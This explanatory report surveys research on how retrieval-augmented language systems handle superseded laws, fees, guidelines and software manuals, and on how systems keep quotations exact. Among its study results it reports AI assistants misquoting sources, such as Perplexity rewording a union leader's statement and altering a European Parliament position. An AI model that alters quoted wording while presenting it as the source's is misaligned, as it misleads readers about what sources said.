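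Without any documents, the models gave the right article and figure for 3.0% of the questions. They did so for 2.7% with the current text of the right article, and for 98.3% with a search over the dated versions.

The 2.7% mostly results from how Cymbler and colleagues chose the questions, so it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary legal RAG fails. They dropped any question that a model had answered from memory in earlier trials, and for all but one of the rest, the current text didn't contain the right figure. The 98.3% is better evidence, because the search had to find the right article by itself before ordinary code picked the version whose dates covered the question. However, 84% of the questions included the article number and all of them gave a date, and a member of the public would often leave out both.

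Software manuals have the same problem, since a function may work in one release and be missing from the next. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) describes a system that identifies which document and release a question is about and searches only there. On the paper's first benchmark, of 100 questions, the system answered 90% correctly, compared with 58% for plain RAG. On a larger benchmark of 869 questions, using GPT-5.4 mini, it answered 94.4% correctly, compared with 40.5% for plain RAG.

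VersionRAG stores document versions in a graph, a network of linked records, but most of the gain came from filtering passages by document and version labels. When Huwiler and colleagues removed the graph and kept only this filtering, accuracy was still 85.5%. That is encouraging for anyone with a large collection of official texts, because labels are much easier to add than a graph.

Much of the remaining gain came from comparing consecutive versions in advance. A setting called PYTHON_PRESITE appears in the Python 3.13 manual but not in the 3.12 manual. Neither manual contains the sentence "this setting was added in 3.13", so no search can retrieve that fact, but a program can work it out by comparing the two. The same method would work for a fee list that gives a new price without the old one.

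Comparison needs a full set of versions, and archives often have gaps. Huwiler and colleagues removed about three quarters of the versions and asked the system again when particular changes had happened. The share of answers that gave the exact version fell from 82% to 20%, but in 85% of cases the system still identified the two surviving versions on either side of the change. A status record could likewise give an end date as a range, such as "between March and September 2019", which is better than a guess or an empty field.

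VersionRAG scored 74.8% on questions about amended statutes, while plain RAG scored 24.5% with the same model. About a quarter of VersionRAG's answers were still wrong, and no lawyer had reviewed the questions.

Some systems treat age as a sign that a text is out of date, which is a mistake for laws and fees. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) describes SmartVector, which ranks passages partly by a freshness score. On an artificial set of policy documents, SmartVector cut the share of outdated answers from 35.0% to 13.3%. By default, the freshness of a valid text halves every 30 days, while a text outside its validity interval gets a fixed 0.05. After about 130 days, a rule that is still in force therefore scores lower for freshness than one that has expired. Developers can change the 30 days, but they would do better to filter out texts outside their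 validity intervals and ignore the age of the rest.

### When an old value comes back

Yadav's *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* describes MemStrata, a memory for AI agents that stores facts with start and end dates and a "superseded by" link. If a new statement gives a different value for the same property of the same thing, the system closes the old entry and opens a new one. For example, "the session timeout is 3600 seconds" replaces "the session timeout is 1800 seconds". The model receives only open entries.

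Yadav tested MemStrata against plain RAG on four sets of such changes. When the models had to answer, plain RAG gave the outdated value in 15% to 40% of cases and MemStrata in 0% to 3%. Yadav's company sells MemStrata, each set had only 20 to 30 cases, and a small model (7 billion parameters) wrote the answers. The test also removed every date and label from the sentences, so plain RAG had no way to tell old values from new ones. Official documents usually contain some dates, though models may not use them properly. They also contain longer sentences than the test did, and on a messier set of texts MemStrata extracted the changed fact only about 44% of the time, compared with 97% on the simple templates.

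MemStrata treated the order in which statements arrived as the order in which things changed. A follow-up paper, *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026), showed what happens when that assumption fails. The test used 130 changes taken from software fixes. The system read all the old values, then all the new ones, and then the old statements again, as if an agent had reopened an outdated file. The new values were still correct because nothing had changed since the second step.

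| System | Outdated answers after the re-read |
|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 46.9% |
| MemStrata's method | 88.5% |
| The same method with a guard | 0.8% |

Before the re-read, the method had given no outdated answers by the same measure. After the re-read, it did worse than plain RAG because it treated each old statement as new and reopened the entry. The guard is a rule that stops the system from reactivating a value it has already retired. Yadav added the rule after seeing the failure and tested it on the same 130 cases, again with a small model.

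The guard would also block a genuine return to the old value. Yadav didn't measure this, but it follows from the rule. If a system receives only the values £30, £45 and £30, in that order, the council may have restored the old fee, or a crawler may have reread the old list. The current fee is £30 in the first case and £45 in the second, so even a better model couldn't tell which is right without more information.

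In the council's case, the source field can supply it. If the system rereads the 2023 list in June, the record already shows that another list has replaced it, and the fee stays at £45. A blog post from March that repeats the £30 figure shouldn't reopen the old entry either, since blog posts don't set fees. If the council brings back the £30 fee on 1 June, it will issue a new list. Once the system confirms that the list comes from the council, it should close the £45 entry and add a new one for £30 with its own start date. Reopening the 2023 entry would make £30 look like the correct fee from February to May, when traders had to pay £45.

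## What language models do when they retrieve an outdated document

A version record can keep a RAG system from retrieving an old permit fee, but many systems don't use one. Huwiler and colleagues describe plain similarity search, with no filter for version or date, as common practice in working systems. An outdated text can then reach the model without being marked as outdated, and the answer depends on how the model handles it.

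### Why search returns the old text

A trader's question about a permit fee matches the old and new documents about equally well, because the question doesn't contain the one number that differs between them. Rules have this problem more than news does, because an amendment usually keeps most of the old wording. In *TimelyRAG*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated several versions each of laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service, and measured how similar the versions were. Average similarity ranged from 0.61 to 0.73. Competing documents in four older test collections about changing facts averaged about 0.35, and those in a fifth averaged 0.58.

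A similarity score also has no direction, so two fee lists get the same score whichever replaced the other. *TEMPS* (2026) points out that such a score can't show that a day lies within a year rather than the reverse. *GVD* (2026) tried to classify how pairs of documents relate. Similarity alone scored 0.56 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. Adding a check on whether each text implies or contradicts the other raised the score to 0.90.

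Answering a question about how something changed requires evidence from more than one period, and search often misses some of it. *TEMPO* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 search systems on 1,730 such questions from Stack Exchange. The best system scored 32 out of 100 on nDCG, a measure that rewards putting the right documents near the top. Its first ten results covered 71.4% of the periods the questions required.

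### One old document against a correct answer

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested what a model does once it has an outdated document. They collected 317 reversals, cases in which a correct answer had become incorrect: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. Examples include the end of *Chevron* deference and the withdrawal or narrowing of advice to give beta-blockers routinely after certain heart attacks. Each reversal comes with a question, the old and new answers, and a short piece of evidence for each answer from an official source with a date.

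The researchers' first measure counts only the errors that retrieval causes. They ask the model every question without a document and drop the ones it gets wrong. They then ask the remaining questions again with the outdated text included.

*P* = answers no longer correct with the old text ÷ questions answered correctly without it

If a model can answer 50 questions correctly unaided but fails 20 of them when given the old text, *P* is 40%. An answer too vague to classify counts as a failure.

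The researchers varied two parts of the prompt. They put the old text under either a neutral heading ("Retrieved documentation from", with the year) or one describing it as "most current". They also either gave no instruction about the text or told the model "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation". The table gives *P* on medical questions for two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

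| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B (51 questions) | Llama 3.1 8B (53 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral heading, no instruction | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" heading, no instruction | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral heading, told to follow the text | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" heading, told to follow the text | 76% | 66% |

The top row is the most useful for judging ordinary RAG, because its prompt doesn't push the model towards the old answer. In the other three fields, the same neutral prompt overturned 29% to 44% of Qwen's correct answers and 15% to 17% of Llama's. The bottom rows partly measure how well the model follows instructions. If it follows a document because the prompt tells it to, it has done what the developer asked, and the mistake is in the instruction. Developers do write such instructions because they want the model to rely on retrieved text over its memory.

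Ahmed and colleagues also compared four models across all four fields, using the strongest prompt. The rates ranged from 17% for Llama 3.1 70B on software to 91% for the same model on medicine. Larger models were no safer overall. When the researchers supplied the current text instead, six models each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly, so the models could clearly use a document, but they used outdated ones too.

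Without help, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answered at least 92% of the questions in every field. One outdated document then overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The paper doesn't specify which prompt GPT-5.5 received. If it was the strongest one, the 74 medical reversals are better evidence of compliance with the prompt than of how the model behaves in ordinary search.

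An automatic judge scored the answers and agreed with human labels on 185 of 200. Its most common error was to mark unclear answers as correct, so the results may slightly understate the damage. A bigger limitation is that each "document" was a single sentence giving a recommendation and a year. A real guidance page has headings, exceptions, links and perhaps a banner, any of which might make the model more or less likely to recognise outdated advice.

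### Dates compared with end dates

In the first experiment, the old and new documents gave different advice. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models respond to validity itself. They took 50 reversals with a clear end date for the old rule and changed only the date of the question, so that the same old text was in force in one prompt and had lapsed in the other. The model had to choose between the old answer and the new one.

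Their second measure is a gap, where *R* is the share of cases in which the model gives the old answer:

*G* = *R*(text in force) − *R*(text lapsed)

A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0. Some prompts gave only the date of the text and the date of the question. Others also stated when the text stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

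| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models switched answers in 6 and 7 of the 50 cases when given dates alone, and in 47 to 50 when given an end date.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably work out from ordinary dates whether a text still applies. That is true, but the criticism is a little unfair because the dates alone don't provide enough information. A text from 2012 and a question from early 2024 don't show whether anything changed in between, and the £40 paper fee had not. A model given only those dates has to recall any change or guess. The result is better evidence about what to put in the prompt. If the status record has a "valid to" date, the model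 should receive it along with the text.

The large models seem to handle the end date as a simple comparison. The researchers took a model's internal state at the question's date from the prompt where the text was in force and copied it into the prompt where the text had lapsed. This moved the model's preference almost completely back to the old answer, while doing the same at the source's date had almost no effect. The parts of the network involved also helped compare ordinary numbers. The analysis used at most 20 cases per model, all chosen because the model already switched answers correctly.

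Even when given an end date, the small models gave the wrong answer in about 29% to 41% of cases. Ordinary code compares dates reliably, so a developer using a small model would do better to let code decide whether the text has lapsed.

Asking the model for the text's status is less reliable. In a separate test, the two small models labelled each medical text as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labelled all 87 outdated texts superseded, but it gave 39 of the 87 current texts the same label, so its labels did not reliably distinguish the two. When told to follow the outdated document, it still failed on 35 of the 53 questions that it could answer unaided, usually by giving the old answer. Qwen labelled 76 of the outdated texts uncertain, then failed on 36 of the 49 questions where it had given that label.

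The labels and the answers came from separate prompts, and the answer prompt did not include the model's own label. Including it might help, but with Llama it would also have discredited almost half of the current texts.

### When the search finds both versions

A search often returns the old rule and the new one together. Models sometimes answer from the old one, even when the prompt explains how to tell them apart. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen models four numbered statements and told them that a higher number meant a newer statement, which replaced any older one it contradicted. With one relevant statement and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers swapped one unrelated statement for the outdated version of the relevant one, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for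 Qwen3 14B, and every new error gave the outdated value.

The "updates" were invented and often contradicted common knowledge. One reattributed *The Marriage of Figaro* from Beaumarchais, who wrote it, to Thomas Kyd. A model that answered "Beaumarchais" may have done so because that answer is true. The effect could therefore be smaller for official fees, where the newer figure is real, although a model may still have learned an old fee better than its replacement.

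In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on real rules. They wrote 3,050 questions about 644 customs documents that the Government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. Each amendment states what it replaces and when it takes effect, so the documents contain the information needed to choose the right version. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and six open models.

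GPT-5.2 averaged 35.4% from memory, 57.1% with a search and 68.5% when given the right documents, which was the best score in the study. With those documents, it correctly answered 86.6% of questions about one named instrument but 75.3% of questions that required choosing the version for a given date. The documents mix Bangla and English and use two calendars, so other collections may be easier.

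The worst results came from 116 questions that opened with a confident statement of the wrong version. No model got more than 27.6% of these right, even when given the correct documents. Placing the correct clauses above the false statement didn't help. The marking was strict about dates, so some of the failed answers may have rejected the false version but given a wrong effective date. Even so, the result is worrying for anyone who pastes an old rule into a chatbot and asks how it applies to them.

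Collection dates can also make the choice worse. A web crawler usually records when it fetched a page, which doesn't show how old the text is. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models two revisions of a Wikipedia page. For example, the older revision listed an ice hockey player's former team and the newer one listed the new team. Both revisions showed the date of their text. The question asked for the player's team on a date after the newer revision. In one prompt, the newer revision's collection date matched the date in the question, and the older revision's was a day later. The other prompt swapped the collection dates.

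The accuracy of five open models fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points when the older revision had the matching date, although the swap should make no difference. Qwen2.5 72B dropped from 77.1% to 28.3%. In a repeat on other pages, models told not to choose by collection date still lost 37.9 to 50.8 points. The effect was large only when the collection dates were close to the question's date, which can easily happen when a system fetches a page to answer a question about "today".

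Two much newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, were hardly affected. Their accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points on the Wikipedia pages. On invented records, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14.1 points at low reasoning effort, but only one of its 256 answers gave the old value alone. The other 35 answers that didn't exactly match the correct value still included it, either with extra text or alongside the old value. At high effort, both models got everything right.

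That is the most encouraging result on recent models, but the newer revision was always in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what these models do when search finds only the outdated one. Both models reason before answering, which may explain their advantage. Switching on reasoning in the open model Qwen3.5 cut its loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points. For weaker models, the safest course is to store the crawler's date in the database but leave it out of the prompt.

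*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) presents another method for handling conflicting documents. It asks the model whether each document contains enough information to answer the question, then gives more weight to documents that do and that let the model predict the next word confidently. The method came first in 28 of 30 comparisons. But an old fee list gives a complete answer to a question about fees, and the model can predict that answer confidently, so neither signal shows whether the list is still in force.

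### Re-ranking by date

Developers can also try to stop the old text before it reaches the model. A re-ranker takes the first results of a search and puts them in a new order. Ahmed and colleagues tested one with this score:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text contains explicit wording about supersession

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. For each question, the index had one current document and two outdated ones. The table shows the share of errors caused by the outdated ones when all dates were correct.

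| Field and model | Plain search | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

The reductions of 4.6 to 10.0 points are modest, and more than half of the answers were still wrong. Without dates, the re-ranker made one case slightly worse and improved the others by at most 4.0 points. With incorrect dates, it never chose the current document. A website that puts a new date on every page when it changes its design could cause such errors.

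Even correct dates may not put versions in order. Huwiler and colleagues note that Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, and that the manual for an older line of software often appears after the manual for a newer one.

Nam and colleagues rank by the validity interval instead of by age. A text whose interval includes the question's date has a distance of zero, and otherwise the distance is the time to the nearer end of the interval. Their system combines this distance with a few others, such as the time between the question and the document's entry into the database, and turns the result into a score called *T*. It then ranks by:

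score = (1 − α) × similarity + α × *T*

The weight α is larger when the question gives a specific date. This weighting raised the nDCG of a keyword search from 20.9 to 28.2 on the generated rules.

A filter that removed every text with the wrong effective dates scored 16.8, worse than plain search. A filter using the true dates scored 33.2, the highest of all. The first filter probably misread some dates and removed documents it should have kept. Filtering is therefore the better choice for a collection with reliable validity dates, such as a well-maintained database of statutes, while gradual scoring is safer when software has to extract the dates from the text.

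Gradual scoring also works poorly just after a rule changes. A permit fee that ended yesterday is only one day outside its interval, so it scores almost as high as the new fee. People are also most likely to come across the old figure in the week after a change.

Choosing the version before giving the model any text avoids much of this. When Oh and colleagues had code select the latest revision available on the question's date, accuracy on questions about the earlier date rose by 15.0 to 30.9 points, compared with giving the model both revisions. The code needs a record of which texts are versions of the same document, and the date the question is about.

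### Outdated knowledge in the model itself

If a search finds nothing useful, or the system never runs one, the model answers from memory. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (*Facts Fade Fast*, 2025) tested eight models on medical questions and found that all of them had memorised outdated information. The models they tracked over time also scored lower on more recent questions. Ahmed and colleagues got a similar result with 12 models, which scored 88% to 100% on medical reversals that were already years old but 61% to 90% on recent ones. The recent questions may also have been harder in other ways.

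In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 721 multiple-choice questions from changes in clinical guidelines. One option matched the current guideline and another matched the version it replaced. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. Llama 3.1 8B chose the current one 54.9% of the time and the outdated one 25.3%.

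Accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines appear more often in the training text because people have had more time to cite them. A model may therefore also be wrong about a rule that changed a few months before its cutoff.

A model may have learned the new fact and still give the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) looked at facts for which four open models could produce the newer version when the prompt included a cue about time. The models still preferred the older version at rates of 4.1% to 10.3%. The cue made the newer answer more likely in all four, so stating today's date in the prompt may be an easy way to help.

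Models seem to store some old and new facts without a dependable record of when each applied, rather than simply preferring old information. This is a serious problem for point-in-time questions, where the superseded text is the right answer. When Guan and colleagues asked models what a guideline from a particular past year recommended, accuracy was about a quarter to a half of that for current guidelines. They also asked whether statements were correct for each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 changed its answers at the right year in 3.6% of the guideline histories and gave inconsistent patterns in 78.2%.

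Search tools gave GPT-5 limited help. With the ToolUniverse toolkit, its score rose from 79.7% to 85.3% on current guidelines and from 37.7% to 51.9% on past ones. With another tool, Biomni, its score on current guidelines fell by about three points. In one failure the researchers examined, the search found the right guideline, but other retrieved documents apparently led the model away from it.

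### Tests of the assistants people use

In most of these experiments, researchers sent controlled prompts to a model, whereas a commercial assistant adds its own search, instructions and sometimes several rounds of reading. The two tests closest to everyday use are less controlled.

The Open Data Institute, a London research organisation, tested 11 models on questions about British public services. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (*The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, 2026) had a model write 22,066 questions and answers based on 2,781 GOV.UK pages. The tested models gave long answers and seldom declined to answer. They included Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wrongly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate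 requires a court order.

The test doesn't show whether an error like that came from an old rule or from no rule at all. It also treats GOV.UK as correct, so a model that repeated an out-of-date source page would be marked right. Majithia and colleagues warn that their answers will become outdated as policies change, so anyone reusing the questions has to check the answers first.

*AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* describes a smaller test that looked directly at facts that had changed. Search Engine World, a trade site for search marketing, ran the test in July 2026, putting 50 questions to 15 consumer assistants in German and English. Forty-four of the questions were about facts that had recently changed, including prices, laws and office-holders. The other six were about facts that had stayed the same.

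The assistants gave 242 outdated or wrong answers, all on facts that had changed. The site reports this as 16% of 1,500 answers, but that total includes questions about unchanged facts. Excluding those questions, the rate is 18%. Mistral, for instance, gave €49 as the 2026 price of Germany's nationwide public transport ticket, which cost €63. Some of the 242 answers had never been right, so not all came from old information.

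| Assistant | Outdated or wrong, out of 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Claude | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 8 |
| Gemini | 16 |
| Google AI Mode | 20 |
| Perplexity | 21 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 52 |

These counts come from one tester and one short period, and the companies have updated their systems since. They also don't show whether a mistake came from the model's memory or from an old page. Search Engine World attributes the differences to how consistently each assistant searched. That may explain many of them, but Copilot visibly searched the web and still did worst. ChatGPT gave the current VAT rate for restaurant meals when asked in German but the old rate when asked in English, so the language of the question may also affect which version a reader gets.

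No assistant made a mistake on the six facts that hadn't changed. One of these facts was the German broadcasting fee. An official commission had recommended an increase that never took effect, and all 15 assistants gave the fee in force.

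## How a system keeps the quotation exact

A system can retrieve the right version of a text and still misquote it when reproducing the words. The model can either write the quotation itself or give a location in the stored document, such as "2023 fee list, sentence 14", and ordinary software then copies the words from there.

### Writing the words or pointing to them

A model writes a quotation the same way it writes the rest of its answer, by predicting the next word. Having the source in its input makes the source's wording very likely but does not guarantee it, so the model may substitute a more common phrase or a number from its training text.

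A system quoting an old figure may replace it with the current one. Suppose a system that answers market traders' questions has the council's 2023 and 2025 fee lists in its input, and a trader asks for the permit fee in the 2023 list. The list contains "A permit costs £30", but the model writes "A permit costs £45" and attributes the quotation to the 2023 list. The error is hard to notice because £45 is the current fee and the link leads to a real document. It doesn't harm someone who only wants to know what to pay, but it gives a trader disputing a 2024 charge false evidence that the fee was already £45. The opposite mistake, putting £30 in a quotation from the 2025 list, would lead a trader to pay too little.

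If the model gives only the location of a passage, it can't change the wording, because it never writes the words. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such system, LongCite, whose developers trained models to cite supporting sentences by their position in the supplied text. The model can still pick the wrong sentence, or the right sentence number in the wrong version. Sentence numbers are also awkward for quoting half a sentence or one cell of a table. Even so, citing by location is the better default for statutes and fee lists, where one wrong digit matters more than a clumsy excerpt.

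### How often models misquote

How accurately a model quotes seems to depend a lot on its instructions. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, Chen and Ou (2026) had models draft education plans for children with special needs from ten invented interviews. Each plan listed the parent's concerns, with a quotation for each. Only 15 of the 32 quotations from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 appeared word for word in the interviews, or 19 if one ignores punctuation. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 38 of 40 right. The prompt asked for concerns drawn from the parent's own words but didn't say that the quotations had to be exact, so the models may have interpreted the prompt differently.

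GPT-5.4 did far better when Zhang and colleagues asked for a short "verbatim passage" with each claim, and 97.4% of its 960 quotations passed their check. The two experiments also used different languages and kinds of text, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap. Chen and Ou raised a small model's share of exact quotations from 25% to 81% by training it on 582 examples.

The best figures for the assistants people use every day come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Of the 1,053 responses that included direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which also quoted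 least often.

One question was about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. The BBC had quoted the head of the Unite union as saying that its members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity quoted this as "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". It kept the figure but changed almost all the words around it, so a check that compared only figures would have missed the error. It also changed the meaning, since compensation is a narrower demand than mitigation.

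Another alteration changed the speaker's claim. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity's answer about Türkiye replaced this with "remain unmet", which turns a statement of principle into a report on the country's progress.

The 12% is a share of responses, so it isn't comparable with the rates per quotation above. It also includes both invented quotations and real ones credited to the wrong person. EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No later round seems to have appeared, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026.

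None of these three studies counts changed figures separately from other misquotations, so they can't show how often a model silently updates an old number. A low overall error rate is only partly reassuring, because the risk is probably highest when the source conflicts with something else the model has read, and none of the studies deliberately tested that.

### Checking a quotation against its source

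When the model writes the words, ordinary software can check them before anyone sees the answer.

1. Load the version that the answer cites. For a quotation from the 2023 fee list, this is the stored 2023 text, even if the council's website now shows the 2025 list.
2. Normalise the quotation and the source in the same way. The software converts curly quotation marks to straight ones, treats different kinds of dash alike, collapses repeated spaces and removes formatting symbols. It never removes digits, decimal points, minus signs or currency signs.
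3. Search the source for the quotation as one continuous string. The match must not begin or end inside a word or number, because a plain search will also find "A permit costs £3" within "A permit costs £30".
4. Handle the marked changes. If the writer added an ellipsis, the software splits the quotation there and looks for every piece, in the original order. It sets aside any words the writer added in square brackets and treats the gap in the same way. Before doing either, it checks whether the ellipsis or brackets were in the source.
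5. Accept, repair or reject. If everything matches, the software prints the source's own characters instead of the model's. If not, the model can choose the passage again, and the software repeats the check. After a second failure, the answer should go out without that quotation.

After repairing any failed quotation, the system has to check the sentences that rely on it. In the example with £45 inside the quotation marks, swapping in the most similar passage from the source would correctly restore £30. But if the model has also written "so the council was charging £45 in 2023" in the next sentence, the answer would then contradict itself.

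Normalising can also change a number. Chen and Ou used a standard Unicode conversion, NFKC, which turns a raised 2 into an ordinary 2. This is harmless in an interview, but in a fee list it would turn a price of £30 followed by a raised footnote number 2 into £302.

The stored copy may be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues used the model GPT-4o to transcribe the figures and tables in their guidelines, then checked quotations against the resulting text. A quotation from a table could therefore pass while repeating a transcription error. Fees usually appear in tables, so a system that quotes them should take the numbers from the publisher's own data or have a person check the transcription.

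### Too strict and too loose

Suppose the full sentence in the 2023 fee list is "A permit costs £30 for each stall, payable in advance", with the price in bold. The text is stored in Markdown, a simple markup format that uses asterisks for bold, so "£30" has two asterisks on each side. The table shows the results of three kinds of check on one correct quotation and two wrong ones.

| Quotation | Exact search, nothing normalised | The five steps above | A looser check |
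|---|---|---|---|
| "A permit costs £30 for each stall, payable in advance" | Rejected, because the asterisks are missing | Accepted | Accepted |
| "A permit costs £45 for each stall, payable in advance" | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted if 95% similarity is enough |
| "A permit costs … £45 … for each stall, payable in advance" | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted if the check skips short pieces |

The exact search rejects a correct quotation because of invisible formatting. A similarity check is worse because it can accept an incorrect one. The second quotation has 51 of its 53 characters right, or 96%, but the two wrong characters are the price it quotes. A longer quotation with the same error would score even higher.

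The last row uses a rule from Zhang and colleagues' checker. When a quotation contains an ellipsis, the checker ignores any piece shorter than ten characters, as long as at least two longer pieces remain. This probably does little harm in clinical prose, but the checker could skip a price such as "£45", which is only three characters long. A checker for prices or dates needs to look at every piece.

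Formatting can account for a large share of apparent misquotations. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to decide whether models' answers broke rules in professional codes of ethics. Whenever the judge found that an answer broke a prohibition, it had to quote the offending words. A word-for-word search found 62.3% of these 1,343 quotations in the answers. Ignoring Markdown symbols and accepting partial matches raised the rate to 93.7%.

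Formatting explains most of that rise. The judge had dropped the Markdown symbols from 288 quotations that were otherwise present. It had shortened or reordered another 133, and 85 didn't occur in the answer at all. Counting only the 288 as additional matches gives a match rate of about 84%. That is the fairer figure for a system that promises exact quotation, because readers can't see that a sentence has been shortened or reordered.

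### Exact quotations that support only part of a claim

Zhang and colleagues tested whether exact quotations let a reader verify an answer without opening the source. They gave 222 clinical questions to 14 models. Another model had written the questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each of the 14 models received the relevant guideline sections and had to attach a short, exact quotation to every clinical claim.

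Eleven of the 14 models attached exact quotations to more than 90% of their claims. The other three, all smaller models, did so for 36% to 57%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims.

The 98.0% is the share of claims whose quotation appears word for word in the guideline, while the 37.1% is the share whose quotation covers every part of the claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia (a dangerous complication of pregnancy). The quotation was exact and covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12-week start, so a clinician would have to open the guideline to check it.

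Of the 645 Claude Opus 5 claims that came with an exact quotation, the quotations fully supported 244, partly supported 399 and failed to support only two. In most of the partly supported cases, the missing evidence was in the sections the model had read. When another model searched those sections for it, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%.

The original prompt's request for a "SHORT" passage also contributed. When the researchers asked instead for a passage supporting every point of the claim, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4. The share with exact quotations hardly changed. Two repeats with the original prompt gave Claude Opus 5 about 43%, so 37.1% is at the low end of its results.

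An AI judge made these decisions about support. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases and agreed with it on about 90%. A different judge, Grok 4.3, rated 29.6% of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims as fully supported, compared with 37.8% for the main judge.

A status notice needs its own citation to pass a support check, because an old text can almost never prove that it is out of date. Suppose an answer states that a permit cost £30 until the council raised the fee to £45, but cites only the sentence from the 2023 list. The check will mark the claim as partly supported, since the 2023 list doesn't include the 2025 increase. If the system then deletes unsupported text, it will remove the notice and keep the old price. The prompt in this study barred models from writing any claim that they couldn't back with a quotation from the supplied sections. Under that rule, a model can give a status notice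 only if its input includes the newer text or the status record.

### Changes that the reader can see

Writers have long had ways to mark their own changes to a quotation. All of them work for outdated texts, but each can go wrong.

| Mark | What it tells the reader | Example | Risk with an outdated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsis | The writer left something out | "A permit costs £30 … payable in advance" | The missing words may include a date or condition |
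| Square brackets | The writer added or replaced words | "A [market-stall] permit costs £30" | A new figure in brackets hides the old one |
| [sic], Latin for "thus" | The error or odd wording is in the original | "A permitt [sic] costs £30" | It wrongly suggests that the old figure was a mistake |
| Editor's note | Someone other than the original author is commenting | [Editor's note: the fee rose in 2025.] | Inside the quotation marks, it can look like part of the source |

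The ellipsis is the most dangerous of these for software, because a quotation can lose its most important words and still pass every check. If the list had said "A permit costs £30 until 31 January 2025", then "A permit costs £30 …" would be an exact quotation with a properly marked omission, but the reader would not see the end date. A system should not be allowed to omit dates, conditions, exceptions or words such as "not", even when it marks the gap.

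"Sic" is the wrong mark for an old fee because writers use it to show that they copied an apparent error faithfully. The £30 fee was correct when the council published it, but a reader who sees "£30 [sic]" may think the council misprinted it.

Replacing the figure in brackets, as in "A permit costs [£45]", follows the convention but still serves the reader badly. Someone who paid £30 in 2024 can't recover the old price from it. The brackets may also disappear when a voice assistant reads the answer aloud or a person retypes it, leaving a plain misquotation. Since quotation marks commit the writer to the source's wording, the correction belongs outside them:

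The council's 2023 fee list said, "A permit costs £30 for each stall, payable in advance." The fee has been £45 since 1 February 2025.

With the quotation and the correction in separate sentences, the quotation can cite the 2023 list and the correction can cite the 2025 list. If the fee changes again, only the correction needs editing. However, someone who copies only the quotation will leave out the correction. Placing the two side by side and naming the list's year in the sentence that introduces the quotation both reduce that risk.

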